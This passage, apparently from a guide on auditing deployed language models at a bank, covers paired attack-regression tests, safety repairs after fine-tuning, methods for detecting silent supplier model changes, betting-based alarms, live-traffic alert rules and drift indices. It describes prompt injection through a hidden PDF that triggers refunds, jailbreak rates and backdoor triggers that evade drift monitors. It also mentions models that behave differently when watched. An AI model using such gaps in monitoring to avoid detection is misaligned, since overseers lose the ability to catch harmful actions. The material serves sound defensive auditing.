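If the update had no overall effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is 7.7, so the auditor can conclude that the new model is easier to attack, at least with this set. The estimated increase is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.1.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and compared 112 successes in 1,000 attempts with 130 in another 1,000, the equivalent statistic would have been only about 1.5, because the 100 attacks that succeed on both models would have added noise and hidden the change.

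When the old and new models differ on only a few attacks, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. If five attacks succeed only on the new model and none only on the old, the statistic is 5, which passes the threshold. But five coin tosses all land on the same side 6.25% of the time, so the exact test narrowly misses the 5% cutoff. Missing the cutoff doesn't prove that the models are equally safe, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

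The calculation also holds only for independent attacks, so 30 rewordings of one idea count as one new weakness. Answers also vary randomly, so an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even if nobody has changed the model. Running the old model twice shows how many disagreements arise this way, and running each attack several times also helps.

A statistical test treats all attacks alike, so someone still has to read the 42. If one of the 30 produces an unauthorised refund, the bank should not release the model, whatever the test result. If the 30 are mostly garbled text that confused the judge, the increase may not be real. The auditor may also want to test each category of attack separately, because an average can hide a large change in one category. But with 20 categories and a 5% threshold, a false alarm is likely even if nothing has changed.

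The set should include harmless prompts too, or the bank could pass the test with a model that refuses everything. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a similar harmless one and counted how often models refused the harmless versions. The bank could pair a request to steal someone's card details with a question about how to report stolen ones, and apply McNemar's test to the refusals.

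If the bank retrains monthly and compares each new model only with the previous month's, each decline may be too small to detect while the total grows. The auditor should therefore keep the last fully audited model and compare each new version with that one as well.

### When paired comparisons mislead

Paired data does not guarantee a reliable conclusion, especially for more complicated questions. For example, the bank might want to know whether an update has widened the gap between attacks in English and attacks in Spanish. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, September 2026) studied this kind of comparison using gaps in error rates between demographic groups. Its simulated audits compared an updated model with the unchanged original on the same records over ten periods. Ceross and Zhu knew the true change in each audit, or a close numerical approximation of it.

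One source of error is that audits, on average, overestimate small gaps between two groups' error rates. Even if the groups have the same error rate, a sample will show a small difference by chance, and because the size of a gap is never negative, these differences don't cancel out when averaged. In one example, the original model has no gap and an update creates a gap of five percentage points. With 500 records from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the audits would on average find an increase of only about three points, because they overestimate the original gap. Averaging the estimates over ten periods makes them more consistent but doesn't reduce this bias.

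The method for calculating the uncertainty interval also mattered. In one set of 2,000 audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two common methods on identical data, with intervals of identical width. Switching from the first to the second raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. In 13 of those 43 audits, the audit reported that the gap had shrunk by more than half a point when it had not. Among audits that reached any conclusion, the share of wrong ones rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. The intervals were supposed to contain the true change 95% of the time, but those from the second method did so only 84.6% of the time.

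Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding in advance how large a change matters and using a method with evidence that it works for the comparison in question. A bank that wants a clear answer might otherwise choose the second method, because the first left 1,919 of the 2,000 audits inconclusive. They also want auditors to report each group's rate, because a gap can shrink when one group becomes worse off. In the bank's case, the gap between languages would narrow if attacks in English started to succeed as often as those in Spanish.

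### Repairs after fine-tuning

If the regression test shows a loss, the bank can go back to the old model or try to repair the new one. Researchers have tested several repairs that need no further training. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training to find the directions in which that training moved them. Where the fine-tuning changes depart too far from these directions, it projects the changes back onto them.

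Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA often reduces harmful answers but can make a model less accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K, the safest repaired version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another repaired version was a much better compromise, with 67.8% accuracy and 3.2% harmful answers. But for Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on science questions, even the safest repaired version gave more harmful answers than the unrepaired one (6.6% compared with 5.7%) and was less accurate.

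Other repairs use a "refusal direction", which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Changing the weights to push activations along this direction makes refusals more likely. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the direction from the original model and insert it into the fine-tuned one. In an early test on a medical version of Llama-2-7B, a simple form of the repair cut the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, from 31% to 4%. On one of the other attacks, the rate rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. Their final method changes only the parts of the weights that respond most strongly to harmful prompts, so that ordinary answers change less.

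Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, package a similar repair as a small, removable add-on that a company can attach to any fine-tune from the same model family. They tested it on eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Before the repair, these models scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the Instruct model, though one scored 6.2 points higher. The repair added about 8.5 points, raising the average above the Instruct model's score. Averaged over safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability, it recovered only about 55% of the loss. On Qwen models, gains in safety came with larger losses on the other measures. The researchers do not claim that the repair withstands attackers who adapt to it.

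The bank can also add a filter or an instruction without changing the weights. In the medical study, a Llama Guard filter on incoming questions cut one model's unsafe response rate from 61.8% to 0.1%, but it also blocked about 7% of harmless clinical questions. Nakao and Takemoto tried adding a line to the prompts of the 17 least safe models reminding them to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

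Safeguards during fine-tuning can also make models refuse more harmless prompts. When Alssum and colleagues tested their method of replaying safety examples while fine-tuning on data that included some harmful material, the models refused between 9% and 16% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

A repaired model has new weights, so neither the March findings nor the tests of the unrepaired model apply to it. The bank should compare it with the last audited model to see whether the repair restored the lost refusals, and with the unrepaired model to see whether the repair damaged anything else. The bank may have adjusted the repair until the fixed set of attack prompts stopped working, so the auditor also needs to test the model with attacks withheld from the bank and search for new ones.

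## Models that a supplier changes

So far the bank has decided when its model changes, because it holds the weights. Many organisations instead send each request over a network to a model on the supplier's computers. If the bank did this, it would have no model file to hash and no old version to restore. The supplier could change the model at any time without telling the bank, which would know the model only by the name it puts in each request.

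### One audit, repeated over 13 months

Facchini measured how well an audit holds up over time when a supplier changes the models. The study tested fairness and included no attacks. Each request told a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch and decide whether to invest and how much. For a given pitch, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini sent each of 216 founder profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model and pitch. Facchini ran three rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in all to models from five providers.

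Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI no longer offered DeepSeek-V3.1 through the form of access Facchini had used.

All the models favoured founders from elite universities such as Harvard over founders from universities such as Utah. Facchini measured this gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For GPT-4.1, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. An advantage for French names over white American ones (*d* = 0.30) disappeared. Changes in the prompts can't explain this, because the prompts were identical to the byte. Five weeks later, the elite-university gap was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

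The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is good but not overwhelming. The fall from 0.47 to 0.37 is statistically significant if each call counts as an independent observation. But the audit used only 36 names, and when Facchini used the name as the unit of analysis, no single effect had changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. A joint test of all nine measured effects still showed a difference (*p* = 0.005). In 2025, Facchini's program did not store the model name returned with each response, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI ran the same model differently or replaced it.

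The successors of the four models also differed from the originals. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's old model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others, and its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. But the successor funded founders from elite universities far more often, and the gap in funding rates between the two groups rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

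### Which conclusions apply to security

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", which holds that how long audit evidence lasts depends on whether the measured property is specific to one model or shared by a class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite universities was shared across the class, since it appeared in all 16 runs of the basic pitch. Its measured size was specific to one model, which a supplier controlled, so the measurement expired even though the bias persisted. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds illustrate it more than they test it.

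The findings about retired and altered models apply to security audits too, because they don't depend on what the auditor measured. Whether a security weakness persists in the next model has to be judged case by case. Susceptibility to prompt injection is probably common to all these models, since they all receive instructions and documents as one run of text, so the bank should expect the next model to have it. A backdoor, or resistance to a particular jailbreak, may be specific to one model. A successor can also be worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.2 initially resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor.

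The size of the change is weak evidence about security. A fall of a fifth is fairly modest in a fairness audit because the audit averages over thousands of calls, but in a security audit, one new message that produces an unauthorised refund can matter more than the average. The DeepSeek result suggests that a successor model might refuse more attacks in its written answers while making more forbidden tool calls, so the auditor should measure both.

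Facchini proposes two remedies: auditing a property across a supplier's whole series of models, or requiring suppliers to keep versions stable, announce changes and identify the model in every response. The bank would learn from a security audit of the whole series which weaknesses it must always defend against, but it would still need to test the current model.

### Pinned versions and deprecation notices

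Suppliers offer two kinds of model name. An alias refers to whichever version the supplier currently prefers, while a pinned name is supposed to refer to one fixed version. The bank should use a pinned name where it can, but a pinned model's behaviour can still change. Of the six companies whose documents Facchini reviewed, Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep pinned models fixed, and even this excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, so an attack test from before that date would have tested the old filter.

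A deprecation notice announces that a supplier will retire a model. The promised notice ranges from none to six months:

| Company | Notice promised for generally available models | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | not yet retired |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | unknown |
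| Google | none for stable versions | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. These promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that customers will get notice when a particular model changes. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for one year, which is longer than any of the promised periods.

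A supplier can also redirect an existing model name to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the switch in a changelog. Facchini advises customers to treat such an announcement, or a deprecation notice, as a reason for a new audit, and to store the model name returned with every response. Stored names will not reveal every change. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while the returned name stayed the same, though Facchini can't rule out ordinary variation between runs.

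### Three faults at Anthropic

A model's behaviour can change without the supplier intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some customers had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

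The second fault, a configuration error on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault arose when new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip). The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic had removed an older workaround that hid the bug because it believed it had fixed the cause.

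Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints led the company to investigate in late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, the company announced that it had found the causes, according to its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025).

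The account is about the quality of answers and does not report any effect on security. But the third fault could plausibly affect refusals, which depend heavily on the first few tokens. If the token that normally starts a refusal becomes unavailable, the model has to begin differently. A hash of the weights would not have revealed any of the three faults. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

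### Comparing answers and probabilities

A customer can look for changes by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Answers vary even when the model stays the same, so the customer has to collect a set of answers each time and test whether the sets differ more than chance would explain.

Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model has changed using only the text of its answers. The customer collects several answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts and counts the character positions at which pairs of answers differ. The test checks whether old and new answers differ from each other more than answers within each group do. To decide whether the gap is real, a permutation test shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often these differ as much as the actual groups do.

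*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, many only slightly altered. Its AUC was 0.67. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sending the prompts once an hour would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A set of 100 algebra questions did better, with an AUC of 0.88, but would cost $332.

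A far cheaper way to detect a change requires the supplier to return log probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest few. The customer repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token and stores these numbers. They fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The method therefore compares an earlier set of requests with a later one. It averages each token's log probability within each set, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and then averages these differences over all the tokens. A permutation test shows whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

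The method costs $0.14 a year at one request an hour, and its AUC was 0.92. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. LoRA, a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning, was harder to detect. After one step, it had changed one small model's weights about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning had.

The researchers then spent more than four months tracking 189 endpoints, which are network addresses at which a company serves a particular model. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing between two yearly audits. However, 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

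Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes the test more expensive there. A dishonest supplier could recognise the letter "x" and return stored numbers. The test can also miss changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

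### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that is almost as sensitive but needs only the model's answers. It relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, and the model's score for the first exceeds its score for the second by *g*. At temperature *T*, the model picks the first with probability

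*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

If the tokens are exactly tied, *g* is 0 and each appears half the time. If a tiny update then raises *g* to 0.01, *p* rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, *p* jumps to 99.995%, and the second token almost never appears. If *g* had been 1 before the update, the first token would have appeared every time at this temperature, before and after, and the customer could not have detected the update. A low temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive to small updates but makes other prompts useless for detecting them.

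To find tied prompts, the customer sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding errors and variation between runs create many near-ties, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The customer records 50 answers to each of five prompts it kept, and every later test needs only three answers per prompt. A prompt with two tied tokens will produce three identical answers a quarter of the time by chance, but all five prompts will do so in the same test only about 0.1% of the time.

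B3IT, a test that detects changes to a model, would cost $2.20 a year to run hourly at GPT-4.1's prices. On a set of altered models its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the best competing method that used only the models' answers at the same cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One is confirmed in Together AI's changelog as a switch from a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

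The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. On two others, the supplier hid the model's reasoning, so they couldn't see the first token. Customers also need to control the temperature, which Claude Fable 5.1 does not allow, according to Facchini. The test can also miss faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in Anthropic's first fault, a test of 15 independent requests has an 11% chance of including an affected one. If 16% go to the wrong server, the chance is 93%.

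### Comparing the service with a trusted copy

If the model's weights are public, the bank can run its own copy and check whether the supplier is serving the same model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to their own copy 100 times. They score each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens appears. For each prompt, they then find where the service's score falls among the copy's 100 scores. If the two models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest over the 100 prompts. A standard statistical test measures how uneven they are.

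The test takes 100 short paid requests, plus 10,000 answers generated on the customer's own hardware. The prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest supplier can't easily single them out. The researchers also simulated suppliers that send only some requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over shares of altered requests from 0 to 100%.

This average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the altered model had a hidden system prompt designed to jailbreak it. The test also detected fine-tuning on harmful answers within one pass through 500 examples. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit versions it was at most 0.13, so the test missed most of them. The test cannot check models whose weights are secret, and the researchers have not tried it against a supplier who knows how it works.

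It handled harmless formatting differences better than model equality testing did. One service omitted the space at the start of each answer, and model equality testing flagged a difference in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, model equality testing flagged a difference in 21% of trials.

### Fixed sets of probe prompts

B3IT's tied prompts suit only one model, and the customer may have to search for new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses the same prompts for every endpoint and needs only the answers. It sends 800 requests, each a few tokens long, and converts the answers into lists of numbers, which together form a fingerprint. For each prompt, it takes twice the average distance between an old and a new answer, then subtracts both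 the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. The result should be close to zero if nothing has changed.

Leshin and colleagues give no price for a fingerprint, but each one takes 53 times as many requests as a B3IT test. In controlled trials, their system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit compression with the first fingerprint after the change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of one provider's live endpoint set off an alarm. Such an endpoint may be using varied hardware or software all the time, in which case an alarm is little help in working out when anything changed.

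### How repeated tests produce false alarms

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still reports a change one time in 20, on average. If the bank runs it daily and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found a similar problem in a common way of monitoring AI judges. Repeating a 5% test after each new observation produced false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

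The bank could use a stricter threshold, such as 0.17% per test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across 30 tests below 5%. But this makes each test less sensitive, and the bank has to decide in advance how many tests it will run in total.

E-values avoid this by accumulating evidence over time. An e-value can be understood as the bank's wealth in a series of bets. The bank starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the model has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If the model hasn't changed, the bank's expected wealth never exceeds one unit, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of its wealth reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it keeps betting. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives the general threshold as 1/α for a false-alarm rate of α, so a 5% rate gives 20.

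Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a tied prompt exactly half the time. Each day the bank sends the prompt once and bets half its wealth on "yes". A win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1 if the model hasn't changed. If an update makes the model always answer "yes", the wealth reaches 1.5⁷ ≈ 17 after seven days and about 26 after eight, when the bank raises the alarm.

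Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the update raises the share of "yes" answers to only 60%, betting half the wealth each time is too risky, and the wealth tends to shrink. The best bet is a fifth of the wealth, which takes about 150 answers to reach 20. That would take the bank five months at one answer a day, or three days at 50 a day. The bank doesn't know beforehand how the answers will change, so it can adjust its bets to past answers, as long as it fixes each bet before seeing the next answer. It can also split its starting money between bets on "yes" and bets on "no".

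A long quiet period can delay detection because the bank may lose most of its wealth during it. After 30 days with 15 "yes" and 15 "no" answers, the bank that always bets half would have about 0.013 units left. If the model then started answering only "yes", the alarm would take 19 days instead of eight.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by starting a new bet with one fresh unit at every step and adding up the wealth of all the bets:

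new total = (1 + old total) × today's multiplier.

This comes with a weaker guarantee. The average number of tests until a false alarm is at least the threshold, so with a threshold of 20 and daily tests, false alarms could come as often as every 20 days on average. A bank that would accept one false alarm a year should set the threshold at 365.

Both versions also depend on an accurate baseline. If the unchanged model answers "yes" 55% of the time, a bet on "yes" at even odds is profitable and the guarantee fails. Zhou and colleagues estimate the baseline from a separate set of earlier examples. Their guarantee holds only as this set grows large, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

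### After an alarm

All these methods can detect that something changed, but not whether the system has become easier to attack. In one of the 37 suspected changes found by log probability tracking, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. Stability Monitor raised an alarm in December 2025 for a model at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The bank could have run a full attack test after either alarm and found no difference.

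Security can also change without triggering an alarm. For example, a supplier might weaken a filter that acts only on dangerous requests. The answers to "x" and other harmless prompts would stay the same, so the bank would learn of the change only by sending attacks.

The bank can repeat its fixed set of attacks to find out whether security has worsened, but it may no longer be able to run the old model for comparison. It should therefore save several answers to each attack at the time of the audit, along with the exact prompts and settings. If an AI model judges the answers, the bank should have the current judge score both the saved answers and the new ones, because the judge's supplier may have changed it too, and a stricter judge would make an unchanged assistant look less safe.

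Li proposes a continuous check on the judge. The bank regularly has the judge rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Because the answers never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's main test, the check correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt had also distorted the main monitor, the check was correct in 110 of 120 runs. Li tested the method on ratings of ordinary answers and summaries, so the bank would need its own human-scored examples of successful and failed attacks.

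## Monitoring the live system

To see what customers and attackers are doing with the assistant, the bank has to record its live traffic and compare the records with set limits. Test prompts can't show this, although they can show that a supplier has changed its model.

Suppose a customer uploads a complaint to a bank's AI assistant as a PDF with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and starts a refund. To reconstruct the attack later, the bank needs the message, the file, the documents the search component fetched, the answer and the tool call, all stored under one conversation number. It also needs a record of which versions of the model, system prompt and tools were in use, so that it can find other conversations exposed to the same weakness.

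| Record | Example of an alert rule | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and uploaded files | Ten blocked messages from one account in an hour | Suspend the account's access to the assistant |
| Answers | An account number that isn't the customer's own | Withhold the answer |
| Tool calls | A refund above $50 without an employee's approval | Reject the refund |
| Permission changes | A new tool or wider permission without an approved request | Restore the old permissions |
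| Hashes of the weights, system prompt and tool settings | Any difference from the approved version | Take the server out of service |
| Blocked attacks | More than 60 in a day | Have an analyst read a sample |
| User reports | A customer reports a payment they did not request | Review the conversation the same day |

An unapproved refund or a wrong hash is always a violation, so the bank needs no statistics to set those limits. Limits on counts are harder to set. If the filter blocks 40 attacks on an average day and the attacks are independent, the standard deviation is about 6 (the square root of 40), and a day with more than 60 would be unusual. But real attacks come in bursts, because one attacker may send dozens of messages, so the bank should check the limit against its own past counts. The bank should also look into a fall in blocked attacks, since attackers may have found messages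 that the filter doesn't recognise.

Fixed rules can't determine whether advice is harmful. For this, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists trained classifiers and language models used as judges. It also lists subgroup checks to find failures that an overall figure hides. If 2% of the bank's conversations are in Spanish, the rate of harmful answers in Spanish could double with little change in the overall rate.

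### From an alert to a rollback

An analyst first has to triage an alert, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and whether the attack is still going on. Triage goes faster if the bank has written a runbook, a set of instructions for a likely incident. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training chapter on a European Union site, recommends runbooks and a response team that includes engineers, lawyers and communications staff. To contain an incident, the team may take the model offline or switch to a safe backup.

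In the refund attack, the analyst could turn off the refund tool and let the assistant keep answering questions. The team would then preserve the records, search other conversations for the same hidden instructions and try to recover the money.

If an update caused the problem, the bank can roll back to the previous version. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a textbook, describes how a model registry makes this quick, and recommends sending a new version more traffic only if its error rate and quality hold steady. The bank must also restore the system prompt, documents and permissions used with the old model, or it will run a combination that nobody has tested. A rollback won't fix a weakness that both versions share, and both are probably vulnerable to prompt injection. If a supplier has retired the old model, the bank can't restore it, so the runbook needs another option, such as disabling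 the tools.

Some suppliers also monitor their customers' agents. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, says that after the company stops a task, customers should not retry it automatically. They should keep the request numbers and tool calls, and have a person review any changes the agent has already made. OpenAI's monitoring runs alongside the agent, so the agent may complete a harmful action before OpenAI stops it. The bank therefore still needs the refund limit in its payment software.

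Coverage also depends on how the bank connects to the model. OpenAI can automatically stop some conversations that use its Responses interface, and for others it only sends alerts. This system doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface. An auditor should find out which interface the bank uses before counting the supplier's monitoring as a safeguard.

### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories.

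| Category | Question | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of correct answers about fees |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Customers who give up and ask for an employee |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Blocked injections and unapproved refunds |
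| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Required warnings in answers about loans |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Changes in customers' debts after they use the assistant |

The report acknowledges that the categories overlap. A slow service is an operational problem, but the cause may be an attacker sending thousands of queries to copy the model. The bank's security team therefore needs access to records that other teams collect.

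Rao and colleagues drafted categories from 23 papers, partly using suggestions from three language models, and revised them after three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops' attendance figures (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216, but their report also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by category and problem, and the team did the same with excerpts from the paper collection, which had grown to 87. This method identifies which problems practitioners and researchers raise but doesn't measure how common each one is. The team did not test any monitoring technique.

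The only barrier listed under security alone is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, such as a model acting differently when it detects that it is being monitored. Most of the other barriers affect security as well as other areas. Participants lacked trusted standards for what to measure, struggled to hire experts, and were unsure how to respond to anomalies. Logs were often scattered across separate systems. At the bank, the search component and the payment software may keep separate logs, and without a shared conversation number nobody can connect the refund with the PDF.

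### The population stability index

The NIST report also lists detecting drift as a barrier, but the bank's lending department probably measures drift already. Lenders use models called scorecards to estimate whether a borrower will default. They may have to wait 12 months to find out whether the estimates were right, so in the meantime they check whether new applicants still resemble the people whose data was used to build the scorecard. The most widely used measure for this is the population stability index (PSI), according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023).

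To apply it to the assistant, the bank sorts conversations into bins, for example by topic. For each bin, *e* is the share of conversations in a reference period and *a* is the share now. The index adds up one term per bin:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*).

Both factors are positive when a share rises and negative when it falls. No term can therefore be below zero, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

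| Topic | Reference share (*e*) | Current share (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Fees | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Loans | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher one may mean that the lender has to rebuild the model. The total of 0.063 would not raise a warning, even though the share of questions about loans has grown by half. The bank would want to know about that increase if the auditor tested the assistant mainly on questions about cards.

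The limits go back to a 1994 book by Lewis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) criticises them as arbitrary because they ignore sample size. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

Whether an index value indicates a real change depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of conversations approximately follows a chi-square distribution, and with three bins it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. For 50 conversations, an index of 0.063 gives about 3.1, which could easily be chance. For 10,000 conversations, it gives about 629, so the change is certainly real even though the index is below the warning level.

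Potgieter and colleagues simulated the problem with ten equal bins. In samples of 50 borrowers from an unchanged population, the index reached the upper limit of 0.25 about 24% of the time. In samples of 500 from a moderately shifted population, it did so 0.03% of the time. That low rate is expected, because the true index in the shifted population was 0.1, below the limit.

A significance test alone would not solve the problem, because it flags trivial changes in large samples. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change significant, with a *p*-value of 0.15%, but hardly anyone would rebuild a model for it. Potgieter and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a shift in any one bin is tolerable, then testing whether the true shift exceeds it. If the bank tolerated five percentage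 points, the ten-point rise in loan questions would trigger an alert, provided the sample was large enough.

A change in how the index is measured can also trigger an alert. If the bank updates the program that assigns topics to conversations, the index can jump even though customers are asking the same questions.

### Why the index misses targeted attacks

Suppose an attacker knows the trigger of a backdoor in the bank's model and uses it in five of a million requests, which moves those five from the cards bin to the loans bin. The share for cards drops from 50% to 49.9995%, the share for loans rises from 20% to 20.0005%, and the index is about 0.0000000002. In a sample of a million, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.000002, more than 10,000 times as large. To push the index to 0.1, the attacker would have to move roughly 127,000 requests from cards to loans.

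A separate bin for strange messages would not help much. If its share of requests rises from one in a million to six in a million, it adds only about 0.000009 to the index. An analyst would notice the rise more easily in a plain count, but the bank would have to know which messages to count, and a trigger can be ordinary text.

The index is still useful for detecting broad changes that other figures miss. The European training chapter cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which overall accuracy did not reveal a large shift in medical data during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a dedicated drift detector did.

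Another approach is to score every answer individually. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) converts answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and averages the embeddings of known safe answers. It then flags new answers that lie unusually far from this average, so a single bad answer can raise an alarm. However, if the distances of harmless answers follow a normal distribution and the bank flags everything more than three standard deviations above their mean, a million harmless answers will produce about 1,350 false alarms. The method may also miss a backdoored answer that reads like any other refund confirmation.

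Tool calls provide better evidence of this attack, because the refund limit in the payment software can catch a single improper refund among a million requests. A backdoor that makes the assistant give bad advice leaves no such record.

### Missing answers, false alarms, privacy and cost

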